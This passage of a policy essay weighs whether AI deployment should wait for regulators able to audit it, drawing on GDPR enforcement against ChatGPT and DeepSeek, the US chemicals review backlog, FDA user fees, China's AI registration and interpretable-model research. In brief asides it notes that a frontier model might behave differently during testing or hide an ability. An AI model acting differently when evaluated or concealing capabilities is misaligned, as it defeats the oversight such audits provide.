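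Osiej and Czarnecki suspect that organisations are afraid of drawing attention to themselves. Finland's authority had imposed five fines and Germany's 26, which fits that explanation, though they admit that the data are too limited to establish a cause. The design of the rule probably matters too, because the hospital itself judges whether a high risk remains. If it finds one, it must wait and explain its plans to an authority that can fine it, but it can start immediately if it decides that a nurse's power to overrule the model is a sufficient safeguard. A capacity condition would fail in the same way if it let applicants decide whether they needed an audit.

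Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority demand information, carry out audits, enter premises and obtain access to data and equipment. The authority can then order changes, impose a fine, or limit or ban the processing, temporarily or for good. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Since the organisation must prove that it complies, failing to do so can itself be a violation.

### Where legality already depends on supervision

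None of these steps makes processing unlawful merely because the authority is weak. The GDPR requires member states to give their authorities enough people, money and technical resources, but a state's failure to do so doesn't make anyone's software illegal. EU law comes closer to making legality depend on the regulator's capacity when data leave the EU.

An organisation can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which finds that the country protects data well enough. Under Article 45(2)(b), the Commission must consider whether the country has an independent supervisor that functions effectively and has adequate powers of enforcement. An Italian hospital's freedom to store records with a Japanese company therefore depends partly on how well Japan's supervisor works, which neither the hospital nor the company can control.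 The Commission, not the supervisor, makes the judgment and must review it at least every four years.

The supervision condition is weaker than it looks, because supervision is one factor among several in an adequacy decision and exporters can often use standard contracts if there is no such decision. The Commission looks at the foreign supervisor's independence and legal powers but doesn't test whether it could find a fault in a neural network.

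The European Commission may also hesitate to enforce the condition when a lot of trade depends on its decision. Its 2023 decision on the United States relied in part on an American board that oversees surveillance. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. The EU's General Court upheld the decision that September, but based its ruling on the facts as they stood in 2023. The decision was still in force in spring 2026, when the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) described data transfers to the United States as resting on a weakening assumption about the rule of law there.

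The EU's Court of Justice made a stronger statement in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), when it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. The court's main objections were that the directive covered people with no link to crime and set few limits on who could see the records. It also objected that companies could store the data outside the EU, because the directive did not fully ensure that an independent authority could check that the data was protected and secure. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires such a check, and the court called it an essential component of data protection.

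One could argue by analogy that a hospital may not use an AI model hosted where no inspector can reach it, but that argument is about access. The court had no reason to ask whether inspectors would understand what they found, since anyone can check whether a company has secured its phone records.

### How ChatGPT left Italy and came back

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later closed the case, lists four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no legal basis for training its models on them. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people, and it had no age check,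 although OpenAI had set a minimum age of 13.

The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The company then blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met those seven, and ChatGPT returned. The company had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and linked to it where people would see it before signing up. It had added forms for objecting to training and requesting deletion, and had named its "legitimate interest" as the legal basis. New users had to enter a date of birth, but a child could enter a false one. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct the false statements. The Garante had already agreed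 that deleting the data would be enough if correction was technically impossible.

These changes reached people far beyond Italy. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with changing, within weeks, a product used by hundreds of millions of people. But no condition required anyone to test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind the service, and ChatGPT still made the same kinds of mistakes when it came back.

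The Garante then built its case through two rounds of written questions. Its best evidence was that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but its lawyers had not started documenting a legal basis until 11 January 2023, and their first draft was dated 24 February. OpenAI argued that it had meant ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR had applied only once Europeans discovered it. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it offers a service. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

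The Garante left two harder questions open and referred them to the Irish authority: whether a legitimate interest can justify training on the personal data of people who never used the service, and whether ChatGPT's false statements broke the GDPR's rule on accuracy. Its reason was legal rather than technical. OpenAI had meanwhile set up an Irish subsidiary, and the Garante thought it could rule only on violations that were already over. It therefore never decided the accuracy question, where examining the model would have helped most.

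### The fine that a court annulled

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment is in charge of cross-border cases. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally charged OpenAI and more than eight months before the Garante imposed the fine.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision for this reason. The court held that the Garante had been entitled to start the case but should have handed it to Ireland as soon as the subsidiary gained recognition. It rejected the distinction between finished and continuing violations, partly because applying it would require an authority to settle the merits before anyone knew whether it had jurisdiction. The court didn't examine OpenAI's nine other objections, so it didn't decide whether the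 company had broken the law.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If they are right, no authority can punish it, and a company could launch across Europe without a European office, wait for investigations to start and then open a subsidiary to end them. The Tribunale di Roma noted that a national authority may still take urgent provisional measures, but the GDPR limits these to three months. A single judge issued the ruling, and the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

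A regulator's capacity to audit includes its legal powers, and here the regulator lost those powers because of the company's actions. A statute that makes deployment conditional on audit capacity should therefore fix which regulator is responsible on the day a company applies. Otherwise a company could avoid a competent regulator by moving its office during the audit.

The emergency order had changed the product in four weeks, while the fine took another 18 months and then failed in court. By March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

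### What the ban cost programmers

Italy's sudden order let economists measure what happens when people lose an AI system they have begun to use. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with Austrians and French people before and after the ban, assuming that the groups would have changed in the same way without it.

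Their abstract reports that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure refers only to the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation published a finished version of a program on a given day. The chance was about 2.4 percent, and it dropped by 1.2 percentage points. Given the margin of error, the true fall could have been anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 percent. Total activity didn't fall significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

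Italians also looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose, and so did use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the time people spent on such workarounds might explain the brief drop.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and reached a different conclusion. Experienced developers produced about as much as before overall, with small losses on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the two business days after the ban, and the quality of their work improved. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong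 in 2023 and that beginners lost time on its mistakes.

*Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian users' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. It cautions that the true effect may be larger, because the estimate includes people who evaded the ban. The studies used different samples and measures, and together they suggest only that losing ChatGPT for a few days in 2023 didn't do programmers much lasting damage and may have helped some of them. The "50 percent" should not be used to estimate the losses a capacity condition would cause.

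The results also don't carry over well to today's much better models, or to a hospital. Programmers could use other tools, including GitHub Copilot, or bypass the block in minutes. A hospital that had reassigned its triage nurses would have no such alternative, and it could hardly send emergency patients' records through an anonymous network to a banned service. A ban on a triage model would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on a chatbot, but more disruptive for those who relied on the system.

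### DeepSeek and the Irish cases

In January 2025 the Garante questioned the companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had suddenly become popular. Garante privacy's *IA* describes the questions, which included what personal data the service collected, from which sources, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Garante privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Garante found this reply wholly insufficient and blocked the service the same day.

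Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) made the restriction definitive as soon as the companies received it, while a fuller investigation continued. The restriction was still in force in March 2026. Around a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek by June. Under the Rome court's reasoning, the company could move all those cases to one country by opening an office there.

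DeepSeek had already published its model's parameters for anyone to download, so an auditor could have had white-box access immediately. OpenAI has never offered the public that access to GPT-4. The Garante didn't need that access, because the companies would not answer basic questions about how they handled data, and testing the model could not have answered them. The order covered DeepSeek's own service, so an Italian firm could still run the downloaded model on its own computers as long as it obeyed the GDPR.

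Ireland's authority has preferred negotiation. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It used the time to ask the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities coordinate, how the GDPR applies to training. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the data. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a capacity condition, because a company waited while its supervisor worked out how to judge the plan. It still differs from one because Meta agreed to wait and the supervisor lacked legal guidance rather than engineers.

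X was less willing, and in August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop the company from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' posts. X permanently gave up that use of the data. In February 2026 the authority opened an inquiry into Grok over sexualised images of real people, including children, but the inquiry does not stop the service. By mid-2026 the Garante had also acted against an add-on for the office programs Slack and Teams that was meant to detect workers' emotions and stress.

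### Who could examine a model

These authorities have strong legal powers, but few of their staff could use them on an opaque model. In 2020 the browser company Brave counted the technical specialists at the national authorities of the EU and the United Kingdom, and found that only a handful of the 28 authorities had more than ten. Half had budgets of €5 million or less. Britain's authority, the largest, had about 680 staff, of whom roughly 3 percent worked on technology.

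Budgets have grown since then. The Irish authority, which is responsible for OpenAI, Meta and X, had roughly 250 staff and a budget of €28 million in 2024. That is large for a privacy office but very small compared with the companies, and the staff count includes lawyers, complaint handlers and administrators. France's authority set up a five-person AI department in January 2023.

The authorities' workload has grown too. EDPB (2023) reported that complaints and investigations were increasing in number and in legal and technical complexity. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, notes that the Commission had already found a significant increase in workload in 2020. An authority that must answer every complaint about a neighbour's camera can't easily spare its only machine-learning engineer for six months.

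### Checking the papers instead of the model

The Italian cases show that a regulator with few engineers can still stop a system from one of the world's most advanced AI companies. It needs lawyers who can write good questions and a law that treats a missing answer as a violation. Such a law holds the company responsible for something it can fix, such as a missing privacy notice, rather than for the Garante's staffing, which it can't control. This avoids the objection that a firm's rights should not depend on a regulator's budget.

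What such a check is worth depends on the harm at stake. In the invented example used earlier, suppose that checking the documents takes half a month. It stops 20 percent of defective systems, because careless makers tend to keep careless records, and wrongly stops 2 percent of sound ones. For a harm of 400, its value is

0.95 × 0.98 × 59 − 0.05 × 0.8 × 400 ≈ 38.9

which equals the value of the four-month inspection that finds 60 percent of defects. A regulator that can only read may thus do as much good as one that can test, simply because it is quick. For a harm of 1,500, the document check is worth about −5, so a ban would be better, whereas the inspection is worth 16.9.

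The 20 percent would probably not last. OpenAI was caught by the date on a draft, and no large AI company is likely to repeat that mistake. Once every maker has a properly dated assessment on file, regulators will find it harder to use the assessments to tell makers who took care over the system from those who hired a good law firm. Regulators also can't learn from an assessment about a fault that the maker doesn't know about. For example, a hospital could have a flawless impact assessment for a triage model that wrongly sends asthmatic patients to the back of the queue.

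The authority might find such a fault by asking better questions, but only if someone there knew enough about medicine and statistics to think of them.

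## Whether waiting for inspection stalls deployment

In the last example, checking the documents did as much good as a full inspection because it took two weeks instead of four months. Both figures leave out the time an application waits before anyone opens it. A small rise in the inspectors' workload can make that wait many times longer.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose the health regulator can finish m applications a month, and a arrive. If applications arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length and the team handles one at a time, the average number of months from application to decision is

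1 / (m − a)

as long as m is larger than a. For a team that can finish 12 a month, this gives:

| Applications a month | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 9 | A third of a month |
| 11 | One month |
| 11.9 | Ten months |
| 15 | No limit; the backlog grows by 36 a year |

The time rises so steeply because a team can't use quiet weeks to review applications that haven't arrived yet. Reviewers who run out of work on Tuesday lose the rest of the week, and when ten applications arrive the next Monday, a team with almost no slack takes months to catch up. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but queues generally get much longer as a team approaches full capacity. A little extra hiring at that point helps a lot. With 11.9 applications a month, raising capacity from 12 to 13 cuts the average time from ten months to less than one.

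In the earlier invented example, each month of waiting reduced the benefit per system by about 1.8. For a harm of 400, inspection was worth only 1.9 more than permitting the system at once, so about one extra month in a queue would cancel that advantage. For a harm of 1,500, inspection would remain better than a ban until the queue added about nine months.

Software fills a queue quickly because it keeps changing after approval. Suppose hospitals use 50 approved models and each is updated every three months. If every update needs a full review, updates alone require almost 17 reviews a month, and three new products a month raise the total to nearly 20. The team of 12 would never catch up. If plans approved in advance, like those the FDA accepts for medical devices, cover four updates in five, the total falls to about 6.3 reviews a month and the average time to about five days.

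Regulators can also shorten the average review, which reduces waiting, as fewer applications would. They can put simple applications through a quicker procedure, or reuse an earlier audit when a vendor builds on a model they have already examined. But an official may put a dangerous system through the quicker procedure, and a defect the first audit missed will pass into every product built on the audited model.

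Incomplete applications add to the review team's workload. If a quarter of reviews end with the vendor sending new data and the team starting over, nine new applications a month require twelve reviews. A team that used to answer in ten days then has no spare capacity.

### A chemicals law that changed its default

The United States has tried both defaults for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical. Until June 2016, the company could go ahead after 90 days unless the agency acted. Since then it has needed an affirmative decision from the agency, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still cannot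 go ahead, according to the agency's *Day 90 Report* (2016).

The new default greatly increased the EPA's work because the agency now had to make a formal decision on every notice. It had previously done so for about 20 percent and let the rest through (EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*). Funding for this work stayed roughly level for six years. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically completed fewer than 10 percent of its reviews of ordinary new chemicals within 90 days. Depending on the year, between 53 and 90 percent took more than 180 days. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two specialists who could assess risks to human health.

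The EPA doesn't consider most of these deadlines missed, because the companies agreed to suspend the review period. A company can refuse, but it then risks a decision based on incomplete information, so the deadline puts little pressure on the agency.

The table uses EPA data on notices for new chemicals, new uses and microbes. Completed reviews include notices that companies withdrew. The last column counts how often companies told the agency they had started making or importing a new substance.

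| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Substances newly in production or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 289 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 224 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 167 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 190 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 114 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 117 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 85 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 124 |

In 2022, the EPA received about 19 notices a month and completed about 12. From 2021 to 2023, it received 190 more than it completed.

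The backlog remains large. On 28 May 2026 the EPA had 453 new chemicals under review, 416 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counted 135 completed reviews in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before. At the 2025 pace, the EPA would need more than three years to clear the queue even if it received no more notices. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), which also counts applications for exemptions, puts the backlog at 571 on 1 June, only 13 fewer than in January.

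Fewer new chemicals now reach the market. Companies reported starting to make or import about 382 substances a year from 2010 to 2015, based on figures in EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, and about 133 a year from 2019 to 2024. The new default may not explain all of this drop of almost two thirds. In October 2018 the fee for a standard notice rose from $2,500 to $16,000, and the number of notices roughly halved the next year (American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023)). But notices had already fallen by about a third before the fee rose, from an average of 617 a year to 416 in 2017.

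Some companies also waited under the old default. When the law changed, 334 cases were pending, and in 199 of them the company had already agreed to suspend the review deadline, usually because the EPA had concerns or wanted to examine the case more closely.

Requiring a decision doesn't always cause long delays. The same rule applies to new genetically engineered microbes, and from 2017 to 2021 the EPA completed 73 to 97 percent of those reviews within 90 days. It received only 13 to 32 such notices a year. Microbes may also be easier to review, but the contrast suggests that the agency's workload mattered more than the requirement.

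### What the chemical reviews found

By April 2025, the EPA had completed 2,267 cases under the new law. It allowed 34 percent of the substances without restrictions and 44 percent with restrictions, such as limits on the amount a company may produce. Companies withdrew another 21 percent. The agency blocked the sale of just 23 substances, either banning them or requiring further tests first, and a court threw out nine of those orders.

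The restrictions are the main benefit the public got from the reviews. They don't show that 44 percent of new chemicals were dangerous, because the agency can also restrict a substance when it has too little information to judge the risk. The statistics don't measure how much illness the restrictions prevented.

Waiting can prolong a risk. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of 19 manufacturers interviewed reported delays, and six said the process gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was small, and the companies wanted faster approvals. But the EPA official in charge had also told Congress that the delays held back new chemicals, including some designed to replace riskier ones.

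Companies cause some of the delay. The EPA studied 94 cases in which it had to redo part of its assessment because the company sent more information after the review began. It redid some of them as many as five times, which could add several months and also delayed other companies' applications (EPA's *TSCA New Chemical Engineering Initiative to Increase Transparency and Reduce Rework*). In Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*, an employee of the watchdog group PEER says that reviewers sometimes get only a chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study. For an AI regulator, strictly checking that each application is complete would take little effort and help prevent these delays, provided that officials don't use the check to postpone the start of the review period.

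The EPA has tried most of the other remedies too. Chemicals made in small amounts qualify for a simpler 30-day review. An official told Bloomberg Law that a backlog of these reviews built up when the agency stopped handling them separately from full notices (*Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*). The EPA then set up a process to clear the backlog with its existing resources. The trade association now says these small-volume cases are moving while the full reviews are not. Under an earlier administrator, the EPA also said reviewing similar chemicals in groups saved time. For biofuels, it combined six risk assessments into one report.

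In September 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it would give priority to new chemicals for data centres. Other applicants will wait longer as a result, because the change doesn't reduce the total work, though it may be good industrial policy. Senator Cramer (2026) said in his opening statement at a March hearing that a draft Senate bill would instead match the length of each review to the chemical's risk and complexity. Congress postponed the reform as the midterm elections approached and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

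The chemicals law is good evidence that a government can change a default without paying for the extra work, as Europe did with its medical device assessors. It is weaker evidence of how long frontier models would wait. Only a few companies make them, each audit is far larger, and a model might behave differently during a test, unlike the chemicals the EPA reviews. A two-year delay would also hurt a frontier developer more, because its model would be obsolete by then.

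### Making industry pay for reviewers

The United States added drug reviewers after companies complained in the 1980s that the FDA took too long to approve new drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the companies agreed to pay fees if the money went entirely to reviewing drugs and the FDA committed to targets for how fast it reviewed them, according to the biotechnology trade group BIO (2026).

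By 2002 the FDA had used the fees to increase its number of medical and scientific reviewers by about 77 percent. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) reports that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But for standard drugs with an entirely new active ingredient, the time rose from about 13 months to 20 after 1998.

Drug approval times were already falling before the user fees began. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) estimated that without the fee programme they would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. They actually fell to 14.2, so the programme accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

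Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than its source. This suggests that PDUFA fees worked by paying for reviewers, and that taxes could have paid for them just as well. That reading fits the findings better than the one in Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), which presented them as evidence that the fees had made no difference.

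Tax money would also have avoided the main objection to fees, which is that they make the regulator dependent on the companies that pay them. Fees now pay for about two thirds of the FDA's drug work. The agency discusses its targets with industry, and Congress must renew the programme every five years, next in 2027 (ITIF, *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, 2025). An agency that angers the industry therefore risks losing much of its staff. However, Carpenter and his co-authors found no evidence that larger drug companies got faster approvals.

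The evidence on safety is mixed. Companies later withdrew 1.56 percent of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 for safety reasons, and 5.34 percent of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But these figures rest on few withdrawals, and the rate rose only from 3.10 percent in the eight years before the fees began to 3.47 percent in the eight years after. In 2008, Carpenter and two other colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, deadlines led reviewers to approve some drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer.

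GAO found that the FDA's work outside drug review, such as regulating food and medical devices, received a shrinking share of the agency's budget, partly because the law that created the fees required the FDA to keep up its own spending on drug review. A health ministry that charged fees for AI audits could likewise have enough staff to approve models but too few to monitor the ones in use.

Money probably wouldn't speed up audits of frontier models as much as it sped up drug reviews. The FDA could hire doctors and statisticians, whom universities had been training for decades, to review clinical trials. Auditors of frontier models are scarce and don't yet have a settled method. The comparison with drugs is much closer for a triage model, because auditing one mostly requires doctors and statisticians.

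### China's registration of AI services

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. In practice, registration works like a licence. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after the first approvals.

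A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks. The first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values". Others include discrimination, privacy breaches and, for services such as medical information, inaccurate answers. The company must ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

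Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were questioning models in batches, often about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. One company said it had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process had taken months.

The regulator registered 64 services in 2023, 238 in 2024 and more than 400 in 2025. It reuses earlier reviews, so a product that only calls a registered model needs just a lighter registration with a local office. A government can therefore process hundreds of AI services a year, at least when it mainly checks their outputs. Officials can prepare the questions in advance, ask every model the same ones and use software to help mark the answers. A model that was wrong a tenth of the time could pass, and that standard would be far too low for triage.

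China's published figures don't show how much delay the system causes, because the regulator lists approved services but not the number of applications, the refusals or the waiting times. Some companies may never have applied. The rules also exempt organisations that don't offer their system to the public, so a hospital could use a triage model internally without registering it. The content tests do little to establish whether a frontier model can break into a computer network or is hiding an ability. A developer can pass them by adding a filter that blocks forbidden subjects, without changing what the model can do.

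### India's two-week requirement

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. An answer from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi had recently angered the government. The advisory didn't specify who would examine the models, what standard they had to meet or how long a decision would take.

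Technology founders and investors objected, and within days a minister said the requirement was not meant for start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission but still asked companies to label unreliable models.

The advisory's permission requirement didn't last long enough to produce a queue, so it provides no evidence of how long models would wait. It does suggest that a government will struggle to defend a permission rule if it can't tell companies how to get permission. The advisory's legal force was also unclear, and a statute with an inspector and a deadline might have survived the same protests.

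### Separating useful delay from waste

Statistics that give only the total approval time don't show how much of a delay was useful. Suppose the health regulator takes seven months to approve the triage model. The application may have sat unopened for six of them, which didn't benefit patients. Or the auditors may have found in the first month that the model gave asthmatic patients low priority, and the vendor may have spent the next six fixing it. In that case, the delay came from correcting the kind of fault the audit was meant to find.

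Published approval times often combine the regulator's time with the applicant's. The FDA's figures for drugs include the months that a company spends answering reviewers' objections, so a drop from 27 months to 14 could reflect better applications as well as faster reviewers. The EPA's data separate the two better. Of the 427 notices open on 1 April 2025, the agency was still assessing the risks of about 189 and was working out how to manage the risks of 102. The other 136, almost a third, were waiting for the company, 55 for information and 81 for its signature on an order. Even the 189 include some that reviewers were assessing again because data arrived late.

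A law that makes deployment wait for an audit should require the regulator to record when an application arrives, when a reviewer first opens it, and when each question is sent and answered. A legislature could then apply the deadline only to the time the regulator is responsible for. It could also see whether hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait, since hiring does little when the delay comes from a vendor that takes four months to find its test data.

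For frontier models, the shortage of staff is likely to be the main cause of delay. By Stein and colleagues' lowest estimate, about 58 people could audit 15 models a year. But a team of that size would have no spare capacity, and under the queue formula there would be no limit on the wait. To keep the average time from application to decision at one month, the team would need about 106 people, even if all of them could work on one model at once. On average, they would be without an audit to do for more than two fifths of the time, which a finance ministry looking for savings would probably see as waste.

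## Whether the rule steers developers toward inspectable designs

A vendor that expects a long wait for an audit will consider whether a different design could be audited sooner. Suppose the triage vendor could sell either its neural network or a points score that a doctor can read line by line. If the regulator can audit the score today but needs another year to learn how to audit neural networks, the vendor may accept the score's lower accuracy in order to start selling a year earlier.

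Suppose either product will be obsolete in 36 months, the score takes one month to approve, and it would earn 5 percent less per month than the network. Over the remaining 35 months, choosing the score would lose the vendor 1.75 months' worth of the network's revenue, so the score is more profitable if the network's approval would take more than 1.75 months longer. If the score earned 30 percent less, the extra wait would have to exceed 10.5 months. Delay matters more for products that become obsolete quickly. If competitors will overtake a frontier model in six months, an extra week's wait loses about 4 percent of its revenue.

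This pressure exists only if the regulator reviews inspectable designs faster than opaque ones. The FDA clears opaque devices without asking why they gave a particular answer, so a device maker gains little from being able to explain one. Developers also need a practical inspectable alternative, and nobody can replace a general-purpose chatbot with a points score.

Patients may bear part of the loss if an inspectable design is less accurate. Using the invented figures from earlier, suppose an inspectable design cuts the audit from four months to one and raises the detection rate from 60 to 90 percent. For a harm of 400, switching to that design is worthwhile as long as sound systems lose less than about a fifth of their benefit. For a harm of 1,500, switching is worthwhile as long as they lose less than about half.

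A regulator short of staff has its own reason to prefer simple designs. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, point out that a regulator can check software's finished decision policy before anyone applies it, which is impossible when people decide case by case. They warn that such checks can take substantial resources if the regulator has to examine the training data. But checking that a model belongs to a fixed set of simple models may take few resources. An understaffed regulator could therefore allow simple models now and bar complex ones until it learns to audit them.

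### What a ban on complex models gives up

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) use a mathematical model to study when a regulator should require lending algorithms to be simple. In it, a lender wants to predict who will repay as accurately as possible. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or more caution about a recession. The lender's best algorithm is too complex for the regulator to fully understand.

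The regulator can ban complex models and allow only simple models that add up a few variables with fixed weights. It then controls the whole model but loses whatever the other variables could have contributed. Alternatively, it can allow complex models and audit a summary of each one, which consists of the weights on a few chosen variables that best reproduce the model's predictions. It can require those weights to match the ones it prefers, but the lender decides everything else about the model.

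Let f be the lender's ideal model and g the regulator's. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with audited complex models if and only if

unexplained part of (f − g) < unexplained part of g

where the unexplained part is the average squared error that remains after the best fit using only the few variables. A ban is therefore the better choice only when the disagreement between the two sides is harder to summarise than the regulator's ideal model.

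In a small invented example, a credit score depends on whether applicants have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. Half the applicants have defaulted, half have a credit line, and the two are independent. The developer and the regulator agree on how past defaults should affect the score, but the regulator fears a recession and wants a credit line to lower it by 4 points. If the law permits only past defaults as an input, every score is 2 points from the regulator's ideal, too high for people with a credit line and too low for the rest, so the average squared error is 4.

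Suppose the law permits both inputs, but the regulator checks only the weight on past defaults. A lender that lowers the score by 1 point for a credit line is 3 points away from what the regulator wants. Every score is off by 1.5 points, for a squared error of 2.25, and the regulator should allow the model. If the lender instead raises the score by 2 points, the squared error is 9 and the regulator should insist on the simpler model. The regulator could eliminate the error by checking the weight on the credit line. An audit should therefore look at the variables on which the lender and the regulator disagree, even if others have more influence on the predictions.

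Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and drew on 518 facts from each credit file. The simple models used five. The table shows how much more often a lender using each model would approve applicants from the racial majority than from minorities, if it approved everyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repaying. For comparison, predicting the same chance for everyone would give a squared error of about 0.13.

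| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates, percentage points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no audit | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex model, audit of what best predicts repayment | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex model, audit aimed at group differences | 0.0 | 0.103 |

The audited complex models were both more accurate and more equal than the simple ones, though compliance left the lender with only about two fifths of the accuracy it had gained from complexity. The pattern also held when the simple models and the audits used ten or twenty variables instead of five.

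A statistician with black-box access could easily do this audit by running the model on a sample of applicants and fitting a regression. But a regulator that cannot do this must compare the simple models with an unaudited complex one, and the advantage of complexity almost disappears. In the test on racial gaps, Blattner and colleagues call the unaudited model only a marginal improvement, by the regulator's standard, over the simple model the regulator preferred. In a second test, about lending in a recession, the unaudited model was slightly worse than the simple one, with a squared error of 0.178 against 0.175. With an audit, the complex model's error fell to about 0.156. These results are much stronger evidence for auditing than for complexity, and they are compatible with keeping complex models out while nobody can audit them.

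The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and that the two differ only in what they want. The fault with asthmatic patients doesn't fit these assumptions, because the vendor and the regulator both want those patients to get prompt care, and neither knows that the model has learned the wrong pattern. A readable score would let a doctor notice the error, but the theory does not account for this benefit.

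### How much accuracy an inspectable model costs

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers usually lose little accuracy by choosing an interpretable model, and calls it a myth that the two necessarily conflict. On structured data (tables of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure), she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared.

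One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet she reports that three rules using only age and past crimes are just as accurate. Having so many inputs also makes clerical mistakes more likely. If people have a 1 percent chance of mistyping each entry, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

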